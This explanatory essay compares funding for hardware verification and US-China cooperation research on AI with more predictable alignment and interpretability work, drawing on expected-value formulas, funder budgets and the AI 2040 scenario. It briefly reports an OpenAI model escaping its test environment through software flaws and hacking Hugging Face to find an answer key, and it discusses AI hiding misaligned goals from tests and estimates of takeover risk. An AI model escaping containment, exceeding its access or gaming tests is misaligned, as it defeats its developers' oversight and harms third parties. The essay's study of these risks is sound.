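# Weighing long-shot verification and cooperation research against more certain AI safety work

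## The two kinds of work, and the money and people behind them

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers try to lower the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, either because people misuse it or because its developers lose control of it. Some work on making AI systems themselves safer, while others work on ways to help rivals, above all the United States and China, agree on limits to AI and keep to them. Money and skilled people are scarce, so funders and researchers have to decide how much of each kind of work to support.

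In the simplest case, a funder with a fixed sum must choose between two proposals. One team of engineers wants to build a device that attaches to the chips companies use to train AI, so that a foreign inspector can confirm what the chips are doing. Another team wants to develop a better way of training AI systems to act as their developers intend. The device could make possible a treaty between two governments that neither would otherwise sign, but it will more likely go unused. The training method will probably do a modest amount of good wherever developers adopt it.

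### What each kind of work includes

The device is an example of verification, which lets one party to an agreement on AI check that another is keeping it. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, gives other examples in its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a change to AI chips, or to the software that runs on them, that makes it easier to verify how their owners use them. With location verification, servers in known places send signals to a chip and time its replies, which shows roughly where the chip is. With workload attestation, the chip's owner can prove something about a computation, such as how much computing power it took, without revealing the AI model itself. An inspector might also use sensors that measure a data centre's power draw or heat to work out whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing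 one.

Cooperation research uses studies and unofficial dialogue to try to make agreements between rival states or companies possible. Examples include joint papers by American and Chinese scientists, private meetings between former officials, and studies of what a treaty would have to forbid. Some funders also use "cooperation" for research on how AI systems will behave towards one another, which is a different subject. Verification and cooperation research depend on each other, because diplomats can promise little that nobody can check, and even a perfect verification device would be of little use if governments refused to talk.

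Predictable safety work is quicker to put into use and gives faster feedback. It includes alignment training, which trains a system to behave as people intend; evaluations, which test what a system can do and how it behaves; and interpretability, which studies the computations inside a model. A team that tries a new training method can often measure within months whether the model behaves better on a test.

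Both "predictable" and "certain", the more common word for this work, are matters of degree. An improvement in test scores today may not carry over to a far more capable system, and a company may ignore a good method that costs it money. Michael Dickens, who surveyed the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, thinks technical research and policy work are both unlikely to prevent human extinction from AI, though he is more hopeful about policy. He notes that every major alignment plan he knows of relies on AI to do much of the alignment research, and he doubts this will work.

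The boundary between the two kinds of work is also less clear than the labels suggest. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, recently gave $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. That is safety work, but its results are very hard to predict. Location verification, by contrast, already has a working prototype, and the United States could use it to enforce its export controls on chips without a treaty. How much of a long shot a grant is therefore depends on what has to happen before it does any good, and funders can list those conditions.

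### Two chains of probability

The expected value of a project is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A long shot is a project that will probably achieve little but would achieve a great deal if it succeeded. For verification or cooperation research aimed at a treaty, nearly all the expected value lies in one outcome, a deal that works:

V = p × (q₁ − q₀) × H

Here p is the probability that a political window opens, meaning a period in which governments want an agreement and can make one. If a window opens, q₀ is the probability that they reach a working deal without the research, and q₁ is the probability that they reach one with it. H is the harm that a working deal would prevent, compared with no deal. Most advocates have in mind a verified slowdown by the United States and China, often called Plan A.

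The middle term is a difference because a grant deserves credit only for its counterfactual impact, the gap between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. That gap can be small for two reasons. Perhaps q₀ is already high, because satellites, spies and inspectors would have been good enough or because governments in a hurry would have paid for the same device themselves. Or perhaps both q₀ and q₁ are low, because the two sides distrust each other for reasons unrelated to checking. Research matters most where the lack of a trustworthy check is the obstacle. The term also combines several requirements: the device has to work, resist tampering, be ready in time, and win the trust of both governments.

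For predictable safety work the corresponding chain is

W = r × a × e × h

where r is the probability that the grant yields a useful result that nobody else would have found in time, a is the probability that developers adopt it, e is the probability that it is effective in the systems that are actually dangerous, and h is the harm it then prevents. There are as many symbols as before, but the path is shorter in practice. No government has to change its mind. A funder can also observe r, and to some extent a, within a few years and correct course, whereas p may stay unknown until the day it matters. The weakest link is usually e, since nobody can test a method on systems that do not yet exist.

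If the two grants cost the same, the long shot has the higher expected value when V is greater than W, which rearranges to

p > (r × a × e × h) / ((q₁ − q₀) × H)

The right-hand side is a break-even probability. If expected value is the right standard, a funder who thinks a political window is more likely than that should prefer the treaty research. The break-even probability falls as H grows relative to h. Much of the disagreement in this field is about how far to trust a very small p multiplied by a very large H.

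Two additions make the first formula more realistic. First, research may change p as well as q, because a government that knows it can catch a cheat may be more willing to negotiate. The value is then (p₁q₁ − p₀q₀) × H, where p₁ is the chance of a window if the research exists and p₀ is the chance if it does not. Second, some verification work is useful even without a deal. Besides export controls, Longview Philanthropy's call mentions devices that limit how fast data can leave a server, which would help a company stop thieves from copying its models. This benefit does not depend on p, so it is added to V separately.

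Both formulas concern marginal value, the good done by the next dollar or researcher. If a hundred teams already work on a problem, the next team is more likely to find what another team was about to find, so r or q₁ − q₀ shrinks. The calculation therefore depends on how much money and how many people each kind of work already has.

### The money

Published totals for AI safety funding in 2026 divide it by funder, not by type of work. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists eleven funders, and its entries add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026. These sums are uncertain because some money is counted twice, when one funder gives through another, and many entries are best guesses. For example, the bulletin's 2026 estimate of $350 million for Longview Philanthropy is double the half-year growth of a figure on Longview's website.

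Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Its money comes mainly from the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even if they are misaligned, is due to get more than $70 million over two years.

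Coefficient Giving gives no separate figure for verification, and it is not clear that the billion includes all of it. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited work on governing computing power and on cooperation between "key state actors". It classed both as governance, a heading that does not appear in the description of the billion. Grants to a new recipient under that call were typically between $200,000 and $2 million a year.

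The clearest public figure for verification funding is the $2 million to $10 million that Longview Philanthropy set aside for its hardware call, now closed. Longview asked for designs usable within one to five years and preferred those that could reach existing chips through a software update or an add-on. It also wanted tamper-resistant enclosures, and teams to try to break what others built. In a version of the call for the Effective Altruism Forum, Longview suggested a dedicated organisation to build a flexible device that could enforce many rules on a chip. The organisation would get a seed grant of $2 million to $10 million and aim for a working device in two to three years. The grant to Resolution is 16 times the top of that range.

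Funding for cooperation research is harder to trace. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum* page records two Open Philanthropy grants, totaling $1,167,513, to the Safe AI Forum, which brings Chinese and Western scientists together to discuss AI risk. Their stated purpose was to support the forum's "work on AI policy", so the total is only an approximate figure for cooperation research. For comparison, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that the Alignment Project, a fund it leads for alignment research, has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

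Individual grants and funding calls from different years make it very likely that verification and cooperation get much less money than alignment and evaluations, but they cannot show what share goes to each. Company spending, which these figures exclude, probably widens the gap. AI companies pay for a good deal of safety research themselves, partly because customers want systems that behave well, and they have less reason to fund ways of enforcing a treaty that would slow them down. Hardware security is a partial exception, because the companies want to protect their models from theft.

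The newest large funder is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI. In early 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion over the following year. According to Bret Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the pledge covers life sciences, jobs and the economy, community programmes and "AI resilience". Only the last of these includes safety research. Wojciech Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* put the resilience grants then nearing completion at more than $130 million, about an eighth of the pledge, and divided the programme among biosecurity, cybersecurity, young people and the safety of AI models. The Foundation has published no separate figure for model safety. The *AI safety funder bulletin* guesses that the Foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, which looks high if "AI safety" means research on the models.

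The Foundation has announced larger sums for other causes, including $100 million for life sciences in April. Soon after, it announced $250 million for research on "economic futures", according to Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced that a further $50 million went to 163 community nonprofits. By December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments and paid out several hundred million, the Chinese business outlet TMTPost reported in *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* (2026). Zaremba calls for public infrastructure to "verify" that companies deploy models safely, but he means checks on the models and does not mention treaties between states.

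Much more money may follow. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection covers every charitable cause and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Even a small fraction of that money would far exceed the present budget for verification.

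### The people, and what a survey found neglected

Money may not be the tightest limit. Fewer than 100 people work full time on the monitoring and verification of frontier AI systems, by a rough estimate from within the field. Coefficient Giving alone has about 70 staff for its AI safety grantmaking, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, and it says that staff time is the main limit on what it can do. It also values a dollar now above a dollar in two years, because organisations need time to hire and expand. If skilled people are scarcer than dollars, a funder with two good proposals may be able to pay for both. The harder choice is then for the chip-security engineer or the diplomat, who must pick one job at a time rather than spread their effort across a portfolio. The values of p and r matter as much to them as to the funder.

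Dickens's survey for Rethink Priorities suggests that there might be a stronger option than either proposal. Rethink Priorities' summary of the survey mentions 34 areas of interest and 77 organisations, which makes it sound broader than it was. Dickens says he had three months and examined only two areas in any depth, advocacy about extinction risk from AI and the effects of AI on animals. He chose advocacy partly because he already believed it was neglected, so the survey is weak evidence on how advocacy compares with verification or alignment.

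Dickens found that the field favoured research of every sort. On the summary's "quick estimates", putting safety policies into practice, such as by drafting bills and briefing legislators, got less than a tenth as much funding as research. Work on AI and animals got less than a twentieth of AI safety resources. Dickens also asked an AI research tool to count technical researchers and policy staff. It counted about twice as many researchers, with twice the budget. He thinks the real imbalance is greater because much of the "policy" it counted had nothing to do with extinction risk. These numbers are rough and predate the large grants of 2026.

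Verification straddles his categories. As research, it belongs to the side he considers better funded, but one of the policy ideas he wants developed is a way to enforce a pause in frontier AI development, which would require verification. His preferred work, persuading legislators and drafting laws, would raise p, the chance that governments want a deal. Verification raises the chance that governments that want a deal get one that works. Because these two probabilities multiply, raising either one makes work on the other more valuable.

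## The case for verification and cooperation research as a long shot

Most people who want more money for verification and cooperation research agree that it will probably come to nothing, but they think funders should support it anyway, for four reasons. A verified deal would be very valuable because it would give every other kind of safety work more time. Few people are preparing for one, so each extra dollar can achieve a lot. The tools take years to build, and a government that suddenly wants a deal cannot wait that long. Finally, leaders who see that the tools work may seriously consider a deal they would otherwise have dismissed, so the research could help make a deal politically possible as well as help it succeed.

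### Plan A and its odds

The fullest account of the deal these advocates have in mind is *AI 2040*, a scenario of about 90 pages that the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, released in July 2026. Thomas Larsen led the work, and his five co-authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the organisation. Their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In *AI 2040*, the team recommends a course of action for governments, called Plan A, and predicts what would follow. The United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, which delays superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, AI would have taken over AI research in 2030 and soon produced superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes the best humans at everything while being faster and cheaper.

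The deal rests on four principles:

- **Buy time.** Governments forbid an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, faster with each round.
- **Total research transparency.** Companies publish nearly everything that happens in the data centres where they train models. Data centres that only serve customers stay private.
- **Diffuse AI broadly.** Several companies in several countries reach the frontier, so that no chief executive or president commands the only superhuman workforce. Kokotajlo expects slower research and open publication to bring this about without much further effort.
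- **Make progress reversible.** If the deal collapses after some years, the world will hold far more chips than before, and the new race will go faster. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the computing power would make AI research about three times as fast. Each side could therefore destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal, either with kill switches or because the Americans had built theirs in Mongolia and the Chinese theirs in Canada.

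None of this works unless each government can find the other's chips and tell whether those chips are training new models. Kokotajlo says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that developing and manufacturing the first hardware for this would cost single-digit billions of dollars. After that, he thinks, monitoring would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

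The team does not expect its plan to happen. It puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours' summary of the interview. Kokotajlo also gives a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the plan does happen. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports a lower range for adoption, 3–15%, from a supplement in which the team compares its plans. The supplement may define Plan A more strictly. Both ranges estimate the chance that governments want a deal and also reach one. A funder should therefore not use 5–20% for p, which is only the chance that a political window opens and must be at least as high as the chance of both.

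Kokotajlo soon became a little more hopeful. In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test used unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment, then hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for an answer key. In an interview for Lawfare in early August, the host said that since this incident Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut his estimate for Plan D, an all-out race, from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo did not dispute the figures. He also said he was encouraged that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had petitioned for the government to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate this with other governments. OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed the petition.

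Plan D's probability fell by ten percentage points and Plan A's rose by three, so the other seven must have gone to outcomes such as a slowdown by the United States alone. By Kokotajlo's estimates, a frightening incident makes leaders much less likely to race but only slightly more likely to make a treaty.

### What a deal would buy

A deal is worth most if safety researchers would have very little time without one. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) recounts a show of hands that Kokotajlo took at a talk to about 100 people. He asked how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its own research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were three months and a third of the lead, which would leave one month for safety work. A show of hands is a crude measure, but about 40% of the audience worked at leading AI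 companies.

Kokotajlo thinks a few months would not be nearly enough to make a superintelligence safe. A capable AI with the wrong goals might notice that it has them and hide them until it no longer needs to, so tests would miss the worst failures. Developers would probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart training with a different design. Safety measures also take time and computing power. He doubts that human researchers could solve the problem even in a decade, but he thinks they might with the help of a great many trustworthy AI researchers working at many times human speed.

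Eli Lifland, another author, estimates the difference in the supplement, as Hamamoto reports. Lifland estimates that in an all-out race, about a year would pass between AI that can automate coding and AI that could seize power, and safety researchers would do a total of 200 years of work. Under Plan A, the interval would be about six years, and researchers would do a total of a million years of work. He puts the chance of avoiding a takeover by AI with the wrong goals at 25% in the race and 72% under Plan A. He says he is not at all confident in the precise figures, only that Plan A is much better than the alternatives short of a complete halt.

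The gap of 47 percentage points overstates the benefit of a deal, because an all-out race is only one possible outcome without one. Lifland gives better odds of avoiding a takeover under the intermediate plans: 40% if the leading company slows down by itself, 45% if American regulation slows all the American companies, and 50% if the United States sabotages China's programme to gain time. Weighting these and the race by the midpoints of the authors' odds for each gives an average chance of about 35% of avoiding a takeover without Plan A. H, the harm that a deal prevents, is then a cut of about 37 points in the risk of takeover, which is still very large. Research that made such a deal one percentage point more likely would lower the risk by more than a third of a point.

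People who are more hopeful about alignment will get a much smaller H. Ryan Greenblatt, also an author, puts the risk of takeover at about 45% in a race but only about 20% if the leading company slows down for a few months. The individual authors' estimates of the risk under Plan A range from 19% to 30%. If these figures are comparable, Greenblatt thinks the delay by one company would bring most of the safety that a treaty would. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk after the same delay at roughly 70%, so for them a treaty would be worth far more. The value people place on verification research therefore depends as much on how hard they think alignment is as on their views about diplomacy.

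Researchers would also have to make good use of the extra time a deal gave them. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. About ten began with the United States and China already agreeing in principle to something like Plan A, and these went better on average. In about two of those games, the players limited computing power without finding out what it was used for. Few researchers could work with advanced AI, so alignment made little progress. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and AI took over. Games designed by the people who wrote the plan are weak evidence that it would work, but this failure shows how much a deal depends on ordinary safety work. Under Plan A, researchers would spend the extra years improving monitoring, interpretability and training methods, which funders of predictable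 safety work already support. A deal would make this work more valuable by giving researchers longer to test their methods on systems close to the dangerous ones.

### Small budgets and long lead times

Verification is still a small field, with few researchers and little funding. In most fields, the first researchers take the easiest and most useful projects, leaving harder and less useful ones for those who come later. Advocates infer that a new team will do more good in verification than in a crowded part of alignment research.

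The inference is weaker if the work is useful only above a certain level of funding. Suppose a treaty needs hardware that costs $3 billion to design and manufacture. Longview Philanthropy set aside at most $10 million for its hardware call, which is a third of one percent of that and would not buy a working monitoring system. The small grant does a great deal of good only if it causes someone else to pay for the rest, for example by producing a prototype that a government then orders in bulk. Kokotajlo has roughly this division of labour in mind. He wants engineers to build prototypes now and chip companies to set up divisions for the purpose. Governments could offer grants, or announce that they may one day require such devices in data centres. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of *AI 2040*, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that he recently recommended grants to organisations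 building the technology.

Alexander estimates that the technology would take one to two years to get ready. Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. If both are right, a two-year project that starts at the end of 2026 will finish about when governments need it. Whether engineers could keep to that schedule is a technical question, but few people would expect the project to help if it started only when a crisis began.

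Advocates expect a crisis. Alexander cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready gets to shape it. Kokotajlo predicts that an American president will one day panic about AI, and he hopes that ideas like Plan A will by then be part of the public debate, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*. A commenter on the AI Futures Project launch post called this "playing to our outs", a term from card games. A player who can win only if a certain card turns up should play as though it will. The commenter thought Plan A was the wrong preparation, because someone might discover a way to build dangerous AI on modest hardware, which nobody could police by watching data centres. The argument for preparing does not depend on whether the commenter is right about Plan A.

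The case for this research depends on how badly governments would need the tools, and Kokotajlo concedes that they could verify a halt without new technology. When the 80,000 Hours interviewer said that Plan A requires technology that does not yet exist at scale, he replied, "That's not true." The two governments could send inspectors to every data centre today to touch the chips and confirm that they were cold and switched off. This would be expensive because chips that are switched off serve no customers. A crash programme to build new, monitored data centres would take 6 to 18 months, and the old ones would stand idle in the meantime. If engineers had already developed retrofit kits that let a data centre run existing models but make it very inefficient for training new ones, most of the business could carry on. Governments could also plan further ahead by requiring monitoring equipment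 in every new data centre, which would make it standard after a few years.

So q₀, the chance of a working deal without the research, is above zero, and the research mainly makes a deal cheaper. This is a weaker claim than saying a deal would be impossible without the research, but the lower cost may be enough to get a deal signed. A president might well sign an agreement that adds 1% to the price of a data centre and refuse one that shuts down the whole industry for a year.

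*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, similarly argues that spending on verification now will give governments more choices later. A leader who decides in 2029 that AI must slow down can choose only among agreements that someone has by then found a way to check. On this view, the research has option value, because the ability to check an agreement is worth having even if it is never used. A funder can accept this without sharing the AI Futures Project's opinion of what a treaty should contain.

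### The plan with the fewest conditions

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher reach a similar conclusion from a more drastic starting point. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compares four courses the world might take. Governments might keep regulating AI lightly. The United States might run a national project to build advanced AI first. Rival states might hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Or states might build the means to shut down dangerous AI work everywhere, which Barnett and Scher call an Off Switch, and later agree to use it.

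The case for the Off Switch is that it depends on the fewest conditions. For a national project to end well, the United States would have to stay ahead, keep spies from stealing its models, avoid war with frightened rivals, solve alignment quickly, and then not abuse the power it had won. A halt mainly requires governments to agree to one and be able to enforce it, without anyone having to solve alignment by a deadline.

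Counting the conditions that must all hold for a plan to work is a useful check, but their number matters less than how likely each one is. Five independent conditions with a 70% chance each will all hold about 17% of the time, so a plan that needs all five is more likely to work than one that needs a single condition with a 5% chance. Barnett and Scher's argument is therefore strongest for people who think solving alignment in a hurry is nearly hopeless, because one very unlikely condition makes the whole plan unlikely to work, however likely the others are.

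The AI Futures Project says that a halt might be better than Plan A. It recommends Plan A because it expects an agreement to halt to break down within a decade or so, before researchers have learned enough from advanced systems to make them safe. The choice between the two hardly matters to a funder of verification, because inspectors would have to find the chips and detect forbidden training under either plan. The relevant p is therefore the chance that governments want any agreement of this general kind.

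### Hits-based giving

A funder who accepts all of this may still hesitate to pay for something that will probably fail. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Coefficient Giving, defended such grants in a 2016 essay, *Hits-based Giving*. He wrote that the organisation was open to supporting work that had more than a 90% chance of failing if the expected value was high enough.

His model was venture capital. Investors in new companies lose money on most of them and earn nearly all their profit from a few. The best prospects often look like bad ideas at first, because someone would already have taken them up if they looked good. An investor who insisted on strong evidence beforehand would avoid many losses but also miss the few companies that earn nearly all the profit. If a foundation makes 20 grants of $1 million, and 19 achieve nothing while one does $100 million worth of good, it does more good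 than a foundation whose 20 safe grants each do $2 million worth, although its record looks much worse.

Karnofsky argued that philanthropy has had hits on this scale. In the 1940s the Rockefeller Foundation began funding research on crop yields in poor countries. That research led to the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving hundreds of millions of lives or more. In the 1950s the heiress Katharine McCormick funded nearly all the research behind the contraceptive pill. He also thought foundations were especially suited to such bets because they answer to neither voters nor shareholders. Verification suits foundations well, since neither AI companies nor governments are likely to pay for enforcing a treaty that does not exist.

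One objection is that these hits were picked in hindsight. For every McCormick, there may have been a hundred rich people who backed a bold idea that led nowhere, so a list of winners cannot show that bold grants do well on average. The best reply is that the argument needs only a very uneven spread of results, which venture funds show even when their failures are counted. If philanthropy is similar, a funder who avoids all likely failures will also miss most of the good it could do. This answers part of the objection by showing that some long shots are worth a great deal, but it doesn't show how to recognise them in advance or whether verification is among them. Karnofsky's advice was to look for problems that are important, neglected and tractable, and to study them closely before deciding.

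Verification also differs from venture capital in that its bets fail together. An investor's 20 companies succeed or fail fairly independently, but 20 verification grants aimed at a treaty all depend on the same political opportunity. If it never comes, all 20 fail, apart from any side uses. A foundation that supports many unrelated causes can absorb this as it would a single bad investment, but one that supports little besides verification is in effect making a single bet. Whether anyone should accept a small chance of a very large gain on these terms is partly a question for decision theory.

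### Whether the tools make a deal more likely

The argument so far could hold even if verification research had no effect on p, the chance of a window. If the research also raised p, it would be more valuable. Suppose p is 10%, and the research raises the chance of a working deal, given a window, from 30% to 50%. The overall chance of a deal then rises from 3% to 5%, a gain of two points. If the research also raises p to 12%, the overall chance becomes 6%, a gain of three points. In this example, the research would lose a third of its value without the effect on p, which is serious but would not defeat the case for it.

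The effect is real only if some leader is already inclined to slow AI down but is holding back for fear that the other side will cheat. That leader must also hear about the tool from someone they trust and believe it would work against a determined opponent. The same must be true of a leader on the other side. Hamamoto describes a passage of *AI 2040* that shows how the fear of cheating might prevent a deal. Under Plan C, the short American slowdown, the United States and China fail to negotiate a deal because China insists on checking compliance itself and the Americans will not let Chinese inspectors into their data centres.

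Kokotajlo has described a device that might get round this obstacle. Chinese auditors would bring their own AI system to an American data centre, where it would search the records and report only whether the company had broken the rules. The auditors would then delete the AI and destroy the device so that they couldn't take any secrets with them, and American auditors would do the same in China. Nobody has built such a device, but if someone did and both sides trusted it, a president could accept inspection without giving away the industry's secrets.

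That shows the mechanism is possible, but other statements by the same people suggest that it is weak. In Alexander's account of Plan A, Washington wants a deal because a series of alarming advances convinces it that events are out of control. Verification then settles how to do what leaders have already decided to attempt. Kokotajlo's revised odds fit this pattern, since the two events he found significant were a hacking incident and a petition. He also told Lawfare that he now regrets having almost nothing important happen in *AI 2040* before the agreement with China, and that the United States should regulate its own companies first. He thinks China is more likely to negotiate seriously with a country that has already made real sacrifices. If so, an advocate who wants to raise p would probably do better to work on American legislation than on chips.

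His remark about inspectors and cold chips raises a further difficulty. If the two governments could verify a shutdown today with no new technology, the lack of tools cannot be the only reason they have not agreed to one. The best answer is again that better tools could make a deal less disruptive. A leader who knows that the only enforceable deal would close every data centre for a year may never let advisers explore the idea, whereas a deal that keeps customers served might at least get a hearing. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how a few leaders think. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says Plan A reads a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed, and no device can make them willing to do that.

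The research could even lower p. A president who believes that monitoring could start at short notice may decide that it is safe to race for another year. Opponents of a deal could also cite the flaws of an early prototype as proof that China would cheat without being caught. These effects may be small, but there is little evidence that the research raises p overall.

A funder could learn more cheaply by asking skeptical officials in Washington and Beijing why they doubt that a deal is possible, and asking again after a demonstration of a working device. If most of them name cheating as the obstacle and the demonstration reduces their doubts, the research can be credited with raising p. If they would still refuse a deal for reasons of national interest, p is unchanged, and even the gain from q₀ to q₁ is probably smaller than advocates assume.

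## The case for more predictable safety work, and how predictable it is

If leaders never want a deal, verification research loses most of its value. Some researchers therefore ask what would reduce the risk in that case. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did so in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025), nine months before he and his co-authors released *AI 2040*. He sorted possible futures by political will, meaning how much governments and companies will give up for safety, and by how much time this leaves for safety research.

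### Greenblatt's plans

| Plan | Who takes the risk seriously enough to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Several governments, which agree on a slowdown and enforce it | About ten years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead over rivals | One to three years |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its own lead on safety | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company that is mostly indifferent | Almost none |
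| E | Almost nobody | None |

Under Plan C, the company uses its few months to work on misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend, and then hands the safety research over to AI systems, quickly and perhaps messily. Plan D resembles the scenario in *Ten people on the inside* by Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. Ten employees are really worried about misalignment, while their company says it cares about AI risk but does little about it. The ten use a small share of the computing power to try to get useful safety research out of the AI systems and prepare for a handover that has some chance of going well. Under Plan E, there is hardly anyone to use the research, so Greenblatt thinks people should work on building political will.

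He put the chance of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, reports that he put it at about 45% under Plan D and has since raised his figure for Plan A to about 19%. *AI 2040* uses the same letters a little differently. According to Timewell's explainer, its Plan B is to sabotage China's programme. In both schemes, Plan A is the treaty and Plan D leaves almost no time for safety.

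Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D. Most people in the field, including Kokotajlo, don't expect Plan A to happen. The CeSIA essay reports that about 40 current members of the US Congress, or 7%, have publicly discussed loss of control or AI that matches humans at most tasks, up from a handful in early 2023. This rough measure suggests that politicians are still far from wanting Plan A, since discussing a danger falls well short of signing a treaty about it.

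### Putting effort where the probability is

The reasoning behind Greenblatt's conclusion can be written as a sum. Let P be the probability of each plan, and let d be the amount by which a project lowers the risk of takeover if the world follows that plan. The project's total benefit is

B = P_A × d_A + P_B × d_B + P_C × d_C + P_D × d_D + P_E × d_E

As an illustration, suppose Plan A has a 10% chance and Plan D a 50% chance. Using Greenblatt's 2025 estimates, Plan A then contributes 0.7 percentage points to the total risk of takeover (10% of 7%), and Plan D contributes 22.5 points (50% of 45%). Eliminating all the risk under Plan A would lower the total by less than cutting the risk under Plan D from 45% to 43.5%.

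A project's value depends on how likely a plan is and how much difference the project would make under it. Plan E has the highest risk, but a better training method doesn't help at a company where nobody will use it. Plans C and D are both fairly likely and include at least a few people who would use the work.

Safety work would also keep some of its value if Plan A happened after all. A company with ten years to spare could still use a test for hidden goals that was good enough for a company in a hurry, but a chip monitor designed for treaty inspectors is of little use to ten worried employees. This advantage of safety work is real but smaller than it seems. Researchers would probably discover the same test during a decade-long slowdown, so having it early would save them some months. Having it early would matter more if the deal collapsed after a year or two.

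The weak point in the argument is that it takes the probabilities as given. The head of CeSIA complains that Greenblatt's framework treats political will as fixed, when people could be working to change it. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the total risk by 0.38 percentage points on Greenblatt's 2025 figures and by 0.26 on his newer ones. If Plan D has a 50% chance, safety research would have to cut the risk under Plan D by roughly 0.5 to 0.8 points to do as much good. A large research programme might manage that, and a large verification programme might make a treaty one point more likely. A funder therefore has to consider both the low odds of Plan A and how much each grant would change the probability or risk it targets.

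### Feedback, adoption and skills

Safety researchers can find out fairly quickly whether their work is useful, which is part of the reason Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction. Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It now picks practical problems that it is well placed to solve, and measures its progress by experiment. Anthropic's team described a similar move a year later. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team had long aimed to fully understand how neural networks work, but now favours research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

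More predictable safety work lets a funder stop early. If a two-year project fails its tests after six months, three quarters of the money can go elsewhere. Engineers working on verification also get feedback, since a colleague can try to break their device, but they can't run an experiment to find out whether the leaders of two countries will want it.

Safety work also takes fewer steps to put into use. A researcher inside an AI company can persuade a colleague to include a new method in the next model's training, and an outside researcher can publish it. Neither needs the consent of the US or Chinese government. For example, Anthropic researchers published a set of training methods in May 2026 that the company has applied to every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5.

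However, companies don't automatically adopt known safety measures. The CeSIA essay quotes Shlegeris as saying he once thought solving misalignment would take brilliant new ideas. He now thinks about 40 measures, none especially hard, would remove much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or willingness to adopt. The essay also cites ratings by SaferAI, a French nonprofit that grades how companies handle risk. Anthropic scores highest, at 35%. A company that adopted every good practice in use somewhere in the industry would score 59%, so Anthropic could gain 24 points without any new research.

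Relations between companies and their safety staff are another bad sign. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, describes several departures in autumn 2026. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and called for a change of culture. OpenAI fired three safety researchers the same week, for reasons they dispute. In the formula for predictable work, *a*, the chance that developers adopt a result, is well below one, and it is much higher for cheap methods than for expensive ones.

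Someone who has spent five years training language models can start on an alignment project right away, but would need a long time to become useful in chip security or diplomacy. This is a strong reason for that person to choose alignment work. It matters less to a funder, who can look for a chip engineer instead, although there are few of them.

### How well alignment training carries over

These advantages matter little if e, the chance that a method works in the systems that are actually dangerous, is low. Researchers cannot measure e directly, but they can measure generalisation, which is whether training on one kind of situation improves a model's behaviour in very different ones.

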